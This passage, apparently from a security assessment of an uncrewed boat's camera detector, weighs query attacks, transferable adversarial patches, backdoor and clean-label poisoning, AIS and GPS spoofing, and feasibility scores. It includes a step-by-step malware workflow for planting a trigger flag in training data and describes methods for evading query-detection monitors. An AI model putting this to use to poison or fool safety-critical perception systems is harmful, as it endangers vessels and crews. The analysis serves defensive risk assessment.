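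Returning on another day also complicates the search, because the search builds on earlier results and the pattern that worked best in bright sun may not be the best under cloud. The attacker has to retest old candidates to find out whether the search is still making progress.

Even five minutes per look overstates how fast someone could query the 2023 Bauza by watching its movements, because they can see at most one detection per dropout. If there are three dropouts a day and half of the looks produce a detection, the watcher gets about two looks per dropout, or six a day. At that rate, 2,000 queries take 333 days with one look each and more than 15 years with 17 looks each.

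Few vessels keep the same software for that long. Retraining the model shifts its decision boundary, so the attacker's measurements of the old boundary become less useful, though they keep some value because patches often work across related models. New sensors can be more disruptive. About two years after the Plymouth assessment, the Bauza was due to receive a commercial navigation system with radar, so an attacker who had begun the four-year search in 2023 would have been only halfway through it.

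### Sixty frames a second

Walter and colleagues argue that the camera's 60 frames a second leave an intruder too little time to compute a new disturbance for each frame of live video. In their 2025 experiments, the ordinary model took an average of 0.098 seconds to process an image on a laptop with a modern graphics processor. At that speed, a 2,000-query search for a disturbance to one frame would take more than three minutes, and the camera would record almost 12,000 more frames in that time.

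A search on a bench copy has no such deadline, so there a fast detector only helps the attacker.

A rate of 60 queries a second seems optimistic for some hardware, because the measured time of 0.098 seconds per image allows only about 10. At that rate, the 25,000 queries would take 41 minutes. The group's more secure system, which compares camera, radar and ship-identification signals, took 0.278 seconds, so the same number would take almost two hours. These times are all short for an attacker who can query a copy undisturbed, so the exact speed of the bench hardly affects the judgement.

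The Plymouth team partly acknowledges that the argument about live video holds only until attack methods become faster or "generalize their targeting", so that one computation works for many frames. Van Lier and colleagues demonstrated something similar on recorded video of military and civilian vehicles. They computed a single faint overlay from footage at 1,500 metres and applied it to footage at the other distances, from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The detector's average precision fell by a median of more than 95 per cent.

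Adding a finished overlay to a frame takes far less time than searching for a new overlay, so an intruder could probably do it between frames. But the researchers had complete access to the model and wrote the overlay directly into the images. Their result therefore weakens the argument from frame rate only for an intruder who has a copy of the model and controls the camera feed. It does not help someone holding up panels in the rain, because distance, light and blur still change the pattern.

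### Detecting runs of similar queries

Most searches submit long series of inputs that differ only slightly. Researchers have built systems that remember recent inputs and raise an alarm when they find such a series. Walter and colleagues mention one called PRADA, which monitors the distribution of queries. Newer systems look for patterns in the order of the queries as well:

- Park (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, analyses how each query changes from the one before, to catch an attack while it is still in progress.
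- *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes a system that links each input to the most similar earlier one and examines the resulting chains once they contain more than 15 inputs. It recognised attacks after about 20 queries on average.
- *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* adds a second test. After finding at least 15 similar inputs, the system checks whether the model's scores depend on the scores before them, as they do when an attacker uses each result to choose the next query.

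Attackers can adapt their queries to avoid detection. One method, OARS, probes the detection system to learn how much variation makes two queries look unrelated, then varies its own queries by that much. In the tests for *Query Provenance Analysis*, OARS attacks succeeded 78 and 88 per cent of the time against two older systems, but only 4 per cent of the time against the new one. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, evaded several systems with an attack that alters the borders of the images during the search and restores them at the end. In their evaluation, randomly cropping and resizing the inputs reduced the success of such attacks by up to 26.5 per cent.

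### Could a vessel use such a system?

The system with the second test needed about 25 megabytes of memory and took about 2.5 minutes to check 30,000 queries on an ordinary server processor, or 5 milliseconds per query. A vessel that can run an object detector could probably run this system too.

False alarms are a harder problem, because a camera produces similar images all day even when nobody is attacking. *Query Provenance Analysis* includes a test on frames from 100 videos of people's faces. The two older systems wrongly flagged 31.7 and 23.7 per cent of the frames, while the new one flagged 0.23 per cent. Even at the lowest of these rates, a vessel processing 10 frames a second would get about 80 false alarms an hour, and its operators would soon stop taking them seriously.

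The test of score patterns did better on ordinary video. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports no false alarms in 100 sequences of 50 camera images, while an older system flagged nearly all of them. But no alarms in 100 sequences is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. At 10 frames a second, a camera produces 720 such sequences an hour, so a 3 per cent rate would mean about 20 false alarms an hour.

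The test also assumes that the scores of harmless frames do not depend on one another. That may be reasonable for a fixed surveillance camera, but less so on a moving boat. As the Bauza approaches a buoy, the buoy grows in the image and its score will tend to rise. Waves can make the score rise and fall regularly. Both patterns over time occur without an attacker. Training the system on video from the vessel might solve this, but nobody has published a test of that approach.

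A vessel also has fewer ways to respond than an online service, which can block an attacker's account. The vessel has to keep observing the sea. It could alert the ROC while the link is up. During a dropout it could enter its fallback state, but then an attacker could stop the mission by triggering the alarm.

The systems are better suited to catching an intruder on the onboard network than an attacker in another boat. Someone who submits thousands of versions of one saved image produces a view in which the horizon never moves, which is easy to distinguish from live footage at sea. A simpler check would be to compare the number of images the detector processes with the number the camera delivers, since any extra images must come from another source. An intruder who runs a second instance of the detector would avoid both checks, unless the operator also monitors which programs run on the computer.

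When the attacker is on the water, it makes more sense to count encounters than frames. At five minutes per look, 20 to 45 queries take about 100 minutes to just under four hours, and the same craft would have to cross the camera's view each time. An operator, or a program that records contacts, might notice this long before the search finished. The attacker could use different boats or spread the queries over several weeks, but then the search would take longer.

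Work on language models suggests where this kind of monitoring fails. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied attempts to copy a chatbot through many accounts, each of which looked ordinary. The monitor caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks. It failed when the attackers held 2.5 per cent or less of all accounts, and it came to treat a slowly growing campaign as normal. Khilar concludes that monitoring can filter out some campaigns but cannot block them all, because it detects a campaign only if the campaign is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of ordinary users. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* likewise finds that results depend heavily on the legitimate users.

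The other craft in view are a vessel's equivalent of ordinary users. A motorboat that repeatedly crosses the Bauza's path with coloured panels would stand out on an empty sea, but it might not in Plymouth Sound during a regatta, when boats with bright sails turn around the same buoys all afternoon.

None of this monitoring can detect queries to a copy of the detector that an attacker runs offline, because the operator never sees them. Ali and colleagues also point out that these systems are not designed to stop attacks that need no queries to the target.

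## Attacks that do not need to query the vessel

An attacker can fool a perception model without learning any of its outputs, so the finding that the Bauza would make a poor oracle covers only some of the ways to attack it. An attacker could also design an adversarial patch using a different model, corrupt the detector's training images, or send false signals to the vessel's other instruments.

### Designing a patch on another model

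A patch transfers if it also fools a model that its designer never used. The attacker still needs a surrogate to design the patch on, but doesn't have to build the surrogate from the target's outputs. For the Bauza, an attacker could download the pre-trained YOLOv8 that the Plymouth developers started from and train it further on other pictures of ships.

Walter and colleagues advise keeping the Bauza's training images secret, because an attacker who had them could train a model similar enough to give "near open-box access" to the original. But similar images are easy to find. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) combined four public collections with 261 pictures of uncrewed craft, mostly small attack boats, for a total of 25,262 images showing 71,501 labelled vessels. Detectors trained on this set found the uncrewed craft in 91 to 96 per cent of test cases. Keeping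 the Bauza's images secret would therefore not stop an attacker from training a competent surrogate, although the surrogate might make different mistakes from the original.

A patch designed on one surrogate may exploit something peculiar to that model. To reduce this risk, the attacker can use several surrogates and lower their average score:

$$\min_{P}\;\frac{1}{KV}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{v=1}^{V}c_k\big(A(P,x_v,l_v,t_v)\big).$$

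This is the earlier objective for a reusable patch, with $K$ models instead of one, where $c_k$ is the confidence score from surrogate $k$. The attacker has complete access to every model in the formula, so the whole search can run on an ordinary computer without a vessel.

### What makes a patch transfer

Developers usually build a detector by downloading a network, called the backbone, that has already learned to extract features such as edges, textures and shapes, and then adapting it to their own images. Two models with the same backbone tend to rely on similar features, so a pattern that suppresses those features in one model often does so in the other.

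*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes more than 20,000 comparisons between vision models adapted from public backbones. Attacks prepared with only the backbone's weights worked much better than query-based attacks and almost as well as those prepared with full access to the target. This raises the risk to the Bauza, whose starting weights are public. The comparisons did not involve ships, so the effect on a marine detector could be smaller.

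The training images matter too. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), the success of one attack depended more on whether the two models shared a backbone. Shared pre-training and training data mattered more for a second attack, which averages over many variations of the image. A patch used at sea also has to work across many views, so it may behave more like the second attack. If so, keeping the Bauza's training images private gives some protection.

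How an attacker makes a patch affects how well it transfers to other detectors. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares patches learned digitally with patches learned in physical scenes, both designed against Faster R-CNN. The digital patches lowered other detectors' confidence by 39.1 per cent on average, and the physical ones lowered it by 52.4 per cent.

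Covering more of the object probably also helps the attack. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested patterns that change a road vehicle's whole appearance. The patterns cut the average precision of detectors not used to design them by at least 47.1 per cent.

### Measured transfer rates

A transfer rate should count only the images in which the target finds the object when there is no patch:

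$$T=\frac{\text{images in which the patch hides an object that the target otherwise detects}}{\text{images in which the target otherwise detects the object}}.$$

Without this restriction, a boat that the detector misses because of spray would count as a success for the patch. It also helps to know how often a meaningless pattern of the same size hides the object from the detector, since any patch covers part of the object.

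Reifschneider's measurements, of small uncrewed craft seen from shore, are the most relevant. The patch was a square on the lower hull, about 35 per cent as wide as the shorter side of the craft's bounding box. Patches tested on the detector used to design them made it miss 18 to 23 per cent of the craft. The rate was 18 to 29 per cent on a YOLO model of a different size, so the patches transferred within the family with no measurable loss of effectiveness. On the transformer-based RT-DETR, the rate was only 5 to 8 per cent.

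Each rate comes from 33 to 37 images. The 18 per cent rate, for example, is 6 craft out of 33, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 34 per cent. The rates on RT-DETR amount to two or three hidden craft and may not reflect any real transfer.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, tested patches on ships in overhead images. They trained three sizes of YOLOv5 on the same dataset. Their patches succeeded 49 to 58 per cent of the time on the model used to design them and 31 to 50 per cent on the other two. Random patches succeeded 7 to 11 per cent of the time, so most of the effect came from the design of the pattern rather than from covering the ship. Liu and colleagues think their success rates are lower than those for patches on everyday objects because a patch is small compared with a ship and can't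 easily cover its important features.

Patches on clothing have reached higher rates. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern that covers about 85 per cent of a person's body. A version made using YOLOv5 hid people from YOLOv2 in 87 per cent of cases.

| Study | Same model | Other models in the family | Different type of detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reifschneider, small craft from shore | 18–23% | 18–29% | 5–8% |
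| Liu and colleagues, ships from above | 49–58% | 31–50% | not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, pedestrians | 90% on YOLOv2 | up to 87% | 4–30% from YOLO to Faster R-CNN |

The last figure in the table is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Huang and colleagues report 77 to 79 per cent for a patch made on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, far outside the table's range. They also found that patches made on a transformer-based detector fooled YOLO models about 74 per cent of the time, while patches made on YOLO models fooled the transformer 16 to 62 per cent of the time.

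YOLO networks differ considerably. When the pattern was made on YOLOv2, a small version of YOLOv8 still found 64 per cent of the people, and a small YOLOv12 found 92 per cent. Seven earlier patches made on YOLOv2 were less effective, and YOLOv8 still found 83 to 98 per cent of the people. An attacker interested in the Bauza would therefore do much better to start from YOLOv8 than from an arbitrary YOLO model.

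Research models may also be a poor guide to commercial products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that 28 of 30 combinations of attack and commercial traffic-sign system showed no effect, but one attack worked every time against one system. An attacker who has only a surrogate can't tell which result to expect. They may not find out until the attack itself, unless they can buy the same product and try the patch on it.

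### Staying hidden during an approach

These rates are for single images, but a boat on a collision course stays in view for some time. One detection is enough to stop the 2023 Bauza, so a patch has to work throughout the approach. If it hides the other vessel with probability $T$ in each of $k$ independent views, the chance that it works in all of them is

$$P_{\text{hidden}}=T^{k}.$$

At $T=0.29$, the highest rate in Reifschneider's tests, the chance over three views is about 2 per cent. It rises to 12.5 per cent at a rate of 0.5 and 66 per cent at 0.87. Over ten views, even a rate of 0.87 gives about 25 per cent.

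Real views are not independent, since a patch that works in one frame will often work in the next, and this helps the attacker. Huang and colleagues encouraged this effect by designing their pattern on sequences of eight frames, with a larger penalty when the detector found the person again after a long run of misses. In physical tests, the pattern lowered YOLOv5's average confidence from 84 to 39 per cent. That average is still above the Bauza's threshold of 0.3, so a detector with that setting would still have reported many of the people.

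Multiplying the rates therefore exaggerates the protection. But it does show why a modest transfer rate helps an attacker less against a vessel that stops for any detection than against one that reacts only after several consecutive detections.

### How strong is the evidence for patches at sea?

Walter and colleagues rank patches among the most likely attacks on the Bauza, partly because patches can transfer between models and partly because the attacker can choose when and where to display a finished patch, such as at a busy harbour entrance.

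The team's own experiment supports only part of this. The researchers used an evolutionary search to design the patch on the same detector it fooled, then added it to the photograph digitally. They did not print it, show it to the boat's camera or test it on another detector. Their statement that patches transfer well relies on earlier research. The newer measurements support this for closely related models, but much less for different types of detector.

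In 2025 the team used open-box access to prepare patches, but the patches made the camera model report objects that did not exist, which is the less dangerous error for the Bauza.

The ranking is still reasonable as a judgement of how easily someone could try the attack, since it takes a computer, a large print and a boat. It is little guide to how often an attempt would succeed. Reifschneider's patches were also digital, so even the figures of 18 to 29 per cent exclude losses from printing and from a real camera.

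### Poisoning the detector before it goes to sea

The Plymouth team has much stronger evidence for poisoning because it tested a poisoned detector on the water. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to behave normally until it sees a particular trigger. The team's version worked as follows:

1. Malware on a developer's computer looks for training images and labels in the usual YOLO format.
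2. It adds a multicoloured flag to pictures of vessels, in various sizes and positions, and changes the label from "vessel" to a new class called "trigger".
3. It makes the same changes to the images that the developers use to check the model, so the poisoned model appears to perform well.
4. The developers train the detector and install it on the boat without knowing about the flag.
5. The attacker displays the flag on or near another vessel.

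On the water, the test boat behaved normally until the flag came into view, sometimes from far away. The detector then immediately misread the other vessel, and the boat failed to avoid it. According to the caption to the published pictures, the two collided.

The poisoned label had to be a class that the module did not treat as a detection. Training the detector to label a vessel as a buoy would have achieved nothing, because the module stops for both.

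This attack needs no queries and no surrogate. The attacker chooses the trigger, so they don't need a long search for a pattern that works. But they do need access to the training data before the developers train the model, so someone has to plug in a USB device like the team's or find another way into the computer.

The team also tried to detect poisoned images with a separate neural network. It found 71 per cent of them, and 88 per cent of its alarms were correct. For every 100 poisoned images, it would therefore miss 29 and wrongly flag about 10 clean ones. The missed images matter because some attacks may succeed by altering less than 0.1 per cent of the training data, according to earlier research cited by the team.

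A backdoor can survive when developers retrain a model on new images, so a poisoned pre-trained model from the internet could carry one into a detector even if all the developers' own images are clean. Walter and colleagues recommend recording cryptographic hashes of the training data, which would reveal later changes but not images that were already poisoned.

### Poisoning without changing the labels

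Someone checking the Plymouth training data by eye could notice the flags or the wrong labels. A clean-label attack avoids both. The attacker makes faint changes to images and leaves the correct labels in place. The developers then train the model on the altered set:

$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{clean}}\cup D_{\text{poison}}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $L$ measures the model's errors and $\theta'$ denotes the trained parameters. The developers train the model as usual, but hidden features in the $D_{\text{poison}}$ images pull the boundary between two classes in the wrong direction.

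*Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM* (Ingle, Patil and Pawale, 2025) tests this on YOLOv5 with images from the Singapore Maritime Dataset. It reports that accuracy on rafts fell from 88.6 to 64.3 per cent while the results for kayaks and ferries hardly changed, so an overall accuracy figure could hide the attack.

The exact numbers should be treated with caution. Ingle and colleagues report that the model labelled 36.1 per cent of rafts as boats, but an accuracy of 64.3 per cent allows only 35.7 per cent errors in total. They also report results for rafts, although their list of the dataset's classes has no separate entry for them. The experiment used only recorded images. The 2023 Bauza stops for both rafts and boats, so mistaking a raft for a boat would be harmless. A vessel that gives way to boats but ignores some other objects would be more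 exposed to this kind of error.

### False AIS and satellite-positioning signals

A false radio signal can mislead a vessel even if its perception model works perfectly. Ships broadcast their course and speed through AIS, which has no reliable way to confirm who sent a message, so an attacker with a transmitter can report a ship that does not exist. Walter and colleagues describe this as one of the most straightforward attacks to develop and test. The attacker does not need to know anything about the perception model, including whether the vessel has one. Retraining the model does not prevent the attack, because the false information does not pass through it.

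A ship can also deceive others by not transmitting AIS. Reifschneider points out that small craft do not have to carry AIS and that crews enter a ship's name and type by hand, so a missing or incorrect entry does little to prove deception.

A false satellite-positioning signal makes the vessel's receiver calculate the wrong position, so an autopilot following a planned route steers to correct an error that doesn't exist. The vessel may head for shallow water even while its detector correctly identifies every boat.

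A false AIS ship would not stop the 2023 Bauza, because its dropout module decides whether to stop from the camera alone. A false position could be more serious if the boat follows its route by satellite during a dropout, as uncrewed boats commonly do. The module would respond only if something the detector recognised came into view. A newer system that avoids ships reported by AIS would be vulnerable to both attacks.

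Attackers can also mislead people and cameras by changing how a real boat looks. According to Reifschneider, Houthi forces in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as camouflage in confirmed attacks, and some of the boats carried dummies. Such a disguise needs no surrogate, patch or query. It works against a system that treats fishing boats as harmless, but would not help against the 2023 Bauza.

### Comparing the sensors

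The usual advice is to add other sensors so that an attacker has to deceive several at once. Tam's *Securing our oceans* gives the example of a model that labelled a warship as a person after someone manipulated the image. Radar would still have shown an echo far too large for a person.

In 2025 Walter and colleagues, including Tam, built a system on this principle. Three small YOLOv8 models read the camera image, the radar display and the AIS display. The system then checks each contact in three ways:

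- The multisensor check looks for a matching contact from another sensor.
- The position check asks whether the matching contacts are in the same place. The system projects positions from the radar display into the camera image and allows for some error.
- The metadata check compares the ship's size as given by AIS with the size of its radar echo. An AIS message from an "oil tanker" fails if the radar shows something the size of a buoy.

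Each check raises or lowers the model's original confidence score $C^{(0)}$ by a fixed amount:

$$C^{\text{final}}=\min\Big(\max\Big(C^{(0)}+\sum_{k=1}^{3}\delta^{(k)}s^{(k)},\,0\Big),\,1\Big).$$

The amount for check $k$ is $\delta^{(k)}$, and $s^{(k)}$ is $+1$ if the contact passes and $-1$ if it fails. The outer terms keep the result between 0 and 1. The developers choose the amounts, and the researchers give an increase of 0.3 as an example. The system shows the new score to the operator but does not delete suspicious contacts.

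To test the system, the team measured the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-C_i)^2,$$

where $C_i$ is the score for contact $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. A lower error is better. If the system gives every false contact a score of 0, the error is 0.

| Test | Models alone | Combined system | Best conventional defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
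| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | none |
| Computed changes to the radar and AIS images | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG compression) |
| Patches in the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (training on patches) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | none |
| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | none |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | none |

The combined system did best when the false object appeared to only one sensor. When a patch made the camera model detect a ship that wasn't there, no radar or AIS contact matched the detection, so the system reduced the detection's score to zero. Training the camera model on 197 additional patches helped much less.

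JPEG compression did better against computed changes to the images, but its results varied more. It can also remove small, distant boats from the images, and it would not protect against a false AIS message.

The results for several false contacts are much weaker. The error rose sharply from one false contact to three, then fell from three to five. The researchers suggest that more contacts give the system more information for checking them, but this fits only the fall. A likely reason for the rise is that a single false contact has nothing to confirm it, while a false AIS message and a false radar echo can confirm each other. The average score of the false contacts fell only from 0.80 to 0.69 when there were three, and from 0.78 to 0.64 when there were five. Both reduced averages are more than twice the detection threshold of 0.3, so many of the false contacts would have stayed on the operator's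 screen.

### The dependence on radar

Walter and colleagues assume that an attacker will find it very hard to forge a radar echo. This is plausible for a large ship, which would require specialised transmitting equipment or an object that reflects as strongly as a tanker, but less convincing for a small one. The team had already found that false AIS messages and a well-placed buoy could fool a basic system that combined the sensors. The size check catches this trick when the AIS message describes a tanker, but an attacker could instead describe a five-metre boat and hang a metal reflector on the buoy.

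The assumption also holds only for attackers outside the vessel. An intruder on the onboard network could alter the radar image without producing any echo. The experiment with computed changes to the radar and AIS images tested this kind of attack, and the combined system reduced the error by only about a third.

The experiments did not test hiding a real vessel, the most dangerous use of a patch on the Bauza. Walter and colleagues suggest that comparing sensors could help there too, but that depends on how the system treats disagreement between them. Suppose that, to remove false ships, the system lowers a contact's score by 0.3 for each failed check. Radar detects a real boat with a score of 0.7, but a patch hides the boat from the camera and the boat has no AIS. If it fails the multisensor and position checks, its score falls to 0.1, which helps to hide it.

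Reifschneider's presence check instead raises an alarm whenever radar shows a craft that the camera does not. A patch that hides a craft from the camera therefore triggers the alarm, provided that the radar detects the craft.

During a dropout, nobody ashore can interpret a doubtful score. A module like the Bauza's would be safer if it stopped for a contact reported by the camera or the radar alone. An attacker could then delay the boat more easily by creating a false contact, but would have to hide a vessel from both sensors to cause a collision.

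## Turning the judgement into a feasibility rating

Walter and colleagues rank patches among the most likely attacks on the Bauza and doubt that querying it at sea would succeed. Judgements in words are hard to compare, especially when different people write them about different vessels. Security engineers therefore often convert them into an attack feasibility rating, a grade for how easily someone could carry out a particular attack. Assessors separately rate how much harm the attack would do.

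### The attack-potential method

One common way to reach a feasibility rating is to add up points for the effort an attack takes, known as its attack potential. The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. It defines the minimum an evaluator must do in an evaluation under a related series, ISO/IEC 15408 (ISO/IEC, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2023). FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, lists five categories of attack potential: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. Evaluators use them to state which attackers a product can resist. At one level of evaluation, the product must withstand attackers with Basic potential, and the evaluator reports remaining weaknesses that would take Enhanced-Basic potential to exploit.

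Carmakers use an adapted version from another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/SAE (2021) wrote it for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, so an assessor who applies it to a boat is borrowing it. The factors themselves are general enough to borrow. As *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains, the assessor scores each attack path on five of them:

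- Elapsed time is how long the attacker needs to find the weakness and carry out the attack.
- Expertise is the skill that the attack requires.
- Knowledge of the item is how closely the owner guards the information that the attacker needs.
- Window of opportunity is how easily the attacker can get access, and for how long.
- Equipment ranges from ordinary tools to several purpose-built ones.

Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, reproduce the points:

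| Factor | Steps and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 week 0, 1 month 1, 6 months 4, 3 years 10, 10 years 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

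The total is a plain sum,

$$S=s_{\text{time}}+s_{\text{expertise}}+s_{\text{knowledge}}+s_{\text{window}}+s_{\text{equipment}}.$$

A total of 0 to 13 gives a high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The scale is easy to read backwards because more points mean a more difficult attack and therefore a lower feasibility. The highest possible total is 57, so more than half of the range falls under "very low", and the rating does not distinguish a laborious attack from a nearly impossible one.

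ISO/SAE also recommend two other methods. One uses the exploitability part of CVSS, a common scoring system for software weaknesses. The other considers only how close the attacker has to get. This would work poorly for the Bauza, because someone in a motorboat can be 50 metres from the camera and still learn almost nothing about the detector.

### Scoring four paths on the Bauza

In all four paths scored here, the attacker wants to put a printed patch on another vessel so that the 2023 detector misses that vessel during a dropout. Every path therefore ends with the attacker in front of the boat, displaying the patch while the link is down. The scores are illustrative. Walter and colleagues did not score their attacks this way, and another assessor could reasonably choose different numbers.

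| Factor | Watching the operating vessel's movements | Staging scenes and reading an intercepted link | Querying a bench copy | Using a surrogate, with no queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19: over 15 years for 2,000 queries with repeats | 4: about five weeks of displays, plus work on the link | 1: hours to search, perhaps weeks to get the copy | 1: a few weeks to train, design and print |
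| Expertise | 6: the search has to work from unreliable yes-or-no answers | 8: satellite links and machine learning need different specialists | 3: published search methods are enough | 6: the patch has to work on an unseen model |
| Knowledge | 3: the module's rules are public, the times of dropouts are not | 7: the link's encryption and data format | 3: where a copy is and how to run it | 0: the base model and ship images are public |
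| Window | 10: at most one detection per dropout | 10: thousands of displays in front of the operators' camera | 4: some time alone with a copy ashore | 4: one display during a dropout |
| Equipment | 0: a motorboat and printed panels | 4: a satellite receiver | 0: an ordinary computer | 0: an ordinary computer and a large print |
| Total | 38 | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| Feasibility | very low | very low | high | high |

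The first two columns match the Plymouth verdict on querying the vessel in operation, and the last matches the team's ranking of patches. The verdict does not apply to the bench copy, so a single entry for "querying the model" would have to cover both 38 points and 11.

The bench copy and the surrogate have equal totals, although an attack developed on a surrogate is less reliable. None of the five factors accounts for the chance that an attack fails. An attacker with a bench copy can test a patch on the real detector before going to sea. With only a surrogate, the attacker has to hope that the patch transfers, and Reifschneider's digital patches hid small craft from related models only 18 to 29 per cent of the time.

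An assessor would do better to write the estimated success rate next to the rating than to include it in the sum by counting failed attempts as extra time. If a patch works once in five attempts, the attacker needs five attempts on average, which adds days or weeks and hardly changes the score. Counting only the time also ignores that a failed attempt stops the boat and may leave a picture of the patch in its recordings.

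### Changing the least certain scores

The scores for time and window are the least certain, along with those that depend on how well the owner protects the link and the copies.

| Path | Changed assumption | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching movements | one look per query, so 333 days | 29 | very low |
| Watching movements | a prepared patch that needs only 12 queries | 23 | low |
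| Intercepted link | the data cross part of the route unencrypted | 27 | very low |
| Intercepted link | the same, and nobody notices the displays | 21 | low |
| Bench copy | the owner locks every copy away | 17 | medium |
| Bench copy | the hardware resists attack and hides the outputs | 26 | very low |
| Surrogate | six months of work instead of one | 14 | medium |
| Surrogate | dropouts are rare and short | 17 | medium |

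None of these changes raises the feasibility of querying the operating vessel above "low". The prepared patch comes closest, at 12 queries with 17 looks each, which would take about 34 days at six looks a day. An attacker who starts with a prepared patch has already done most of the work on a surrogate and is using the vessel to test the result.

The bench copy's feasibility rating can range from one end of the scale to the other, depending almost entirely on things the owner controls, such as who can reach the Yellow Tin and whether the onboard computer shows its outputs to anyone who plugs in a screen. An assessor with one day to check facts should therefore spend it on the copies.

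If a vessel uses a commercial detector, an attacker could buy a copy. Counting the unit as specialised equipment and the required knowledge as public gives 12 points, which is a high feasibility rating. If the attacker also had to open the unit and bypass its cameras, the work would need an expert, and the total would rise to 15, which is a medium rating.

Both paths rated high are only three points below the boundary with medium, so a change in the time scale could alter their rating. If a month scored 4 points instead of 1, the bench copy and the surrogate would each total 14 and become medium, though they would still be far easier than either path that queries the boat at sea. An assessor should therefore check the time steps given by Röttgermann and colleagues against the standard before relying on them.

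### Why elapsed time has to stay in the sum

Many organisations score feasibility with a simpler scheme called HEAVENS, which leaves out elapsed time and gives each of the other four factors 0 to 3 points. Röttgermann and colleagues compared the two schemes on all 256 combinations of these four factors, setting the missing time score to half the sum of the other four scores. The ratings agreed in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level.

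That result depends on the assumption that attacks which are hard in other respects also take longer. That assumption understates the effort of watching the Bauza, which takes far longer than one would expect from the other four scores. On the HEAVENS scale, watching the boat scores 6, and the bench copy and the surrogate score 4 each. All three are rated "medium", although the full method puts watching the boat at the opposite end of the scale from the other two. Time is the factor that determines whether this kind of attack is practicable.

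Röttgermann and colleagues also expect different experts to give different scores, and say that a counting scheme cannot remove this uncertainty. If the first assessor writes a reason beside each score, a second assessor can at least see where they disagree.

### The case for rating plausible attackers

Several scores above depend on a belief about what an attacker can reach, and researchers disagree about how much weight to give such beliefs. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against systems built on machine learning, and that security practitioners have therefore given adversarial attacks low priority. The title adapts "real attackers guess", a remark that attendees from industry kept repeating at a 2022 research seminar.

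In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues describe looking for counterexamples. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company with a detector for phishing sites, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

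The slides also describe a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that any measure of an attack's effort has to include people's time as well as queries and computing. This applies directly to the Bauza, where each query takes a crew several minutes and the computing costs almost nothing.

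Two other papers reason in the same way:

- *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns software that looks for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't query such software or see its gradients, so the paper treats blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack. The nearest equivalent at sea is a tarpaulin over the hull or a warlike crew in a fishing boat.
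- *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews documented "real-world" attacks, mainly from a collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. Academics carried out some of them without malice, and it is unclear who would want to do the same in earnest. The Plymouth sea trial belongs in this group. It is strong evidence that poisoning can work, but no evidence that anyone intends to try it.

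Published success rates can also overstate how well query attacks work. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, cite reports of over 95 per cent success with fewer than 1,000 queries. When they attacked commercial cloud services instead of models on their own computers, the attacks were less effective than those reports had suggested, which they attribute to several common mistakes in the earlier tests. Cloud services, unlike a boat's perception model, are built to accept images from strangers, so the drop in effectiveness is likely to be greater on a boat.

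This evidence applies more to criminals than to navies. A phisher sends out pages in bulk and loses little when a detector catches one, so low-effort tricks are worth using. A navy that wants to get past one class of uncrewed vessel has fewer targets, more money and perhaps years to prepare. An incident database also leaves out any attack that nobody recognised as one. Apruzzese and colleagues end their discussion of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

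### The case for testing against the strongest attacker

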